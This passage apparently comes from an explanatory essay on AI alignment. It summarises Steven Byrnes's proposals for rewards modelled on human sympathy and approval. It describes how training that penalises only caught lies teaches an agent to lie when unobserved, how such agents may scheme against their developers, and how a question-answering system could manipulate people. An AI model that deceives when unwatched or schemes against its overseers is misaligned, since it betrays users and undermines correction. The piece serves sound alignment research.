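Some readers doubted that the last stage is very safe. To suggest a good advertising slogan, a system needs a model of human psychology and some ability to search for what works. So a question-answering system could still be good at manipulating people, especially if it had learned to outwit rivals.

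### Rewards modelled on human social drives

Ngo expected most of an agent's behaviour to depend little on the specific reward function. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, considers the choice of reward function the most important way to influence a future AI's motives. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short appeal from December 2025, he points out that a program learning a board game becomes extremely good at losing if the programmers reverse the signs of its reward. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because replacing berries with stones might change an agent's motives very little, while a reward for other people's happiness might change them a great deal.

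Byrnes thinks most reward functions are seriously flawed because they depend only on what an agent visibly does. A penalty for lying is therefore in effect a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point, getting caught loses it 20, and the trainers catch 10% of lies. Lying loses 1 point on average, so training discourages it. But lies that nobody will check still gain 1 point each, so training teaches an agent that can identify them to tell them. In *Reward Function Design*, a longer companion piece, Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way will eventually scheme against its developers.

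Byrnes's alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. He believes the human brain works like this. For example, a person may realise an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment, and feel pleased although nothing new has happened. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes giving an AI two rewards of this kind. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that somebody approves of you. Byrnes would leave out pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to provoke enemies, so his AI should have less reason for spite than the envious agents of Hughes and colleagues.

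A powerful AI with sympathy alone might put everyone on heroin to maximize their pleasure. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. People often imagine how they would look to those they admire, and Byrnes thinks this habit develops into pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of others' wishes.

To build such rewards, programmers would have to find the AI's concepts of human emotions inside its network and label them. The AI would also have to use these concepts when it thinks about real people, and the program would have to turn the resulting thoughts into reward. Byrnes suggests having the AI watch many videos of people and then talk with some of them. He has no complete model of human emotions to guide the labelling and doesn't know how to get one soon.

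Even if the programmers managed all this, the AI might care about the wrong things. It could be indifferent to people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its honesty might also depend on a fear of getting caught, and that fear would disappear once the AI was much more powerful than anyone who could catch it. Byrnes thinks pride can make people honest even in private, but he doesn't expect this to happen automatically. If approval depends on how the AI comes across, it may find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. He therefore prefers to start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it.

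Another problem is when to stop updating the AI's reactions. Suppose programmers label some of its thoughts as honest or dishonest and train its reactions on these labels. If they continue indefinitely, some labels will eventually be wrong, and the AI will learn the wrong reactions from them. If they stop, the old reactions may lose their meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continuing. He describes a similar choice between permanently fixing some of the AI's values, which could prevent moral progress, and letting them change unpredictably.

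He expects even his favourite version of the plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse. He designed it for AI that learns much like the human brain, which nobody has built, so a full test isn't possible yet. But researchers could test parts of it on existing systems, for instance by checking whether a reward based on a network's internal concept of honesty reduces lies that nobody would catch.

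A reader commenting on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* questions whether any single reward could be enough. If a very capable agent pursues one reward hard enough, it will probably find extreme ways to increase it, however carefully the reward is designed. The reader argues that designers also need to consider pretraining, the training environment and ways to inspect the network. Byrnes's rewards already depend on inspecting the network, but he says much less about which other agents the AI should meet while it learns.
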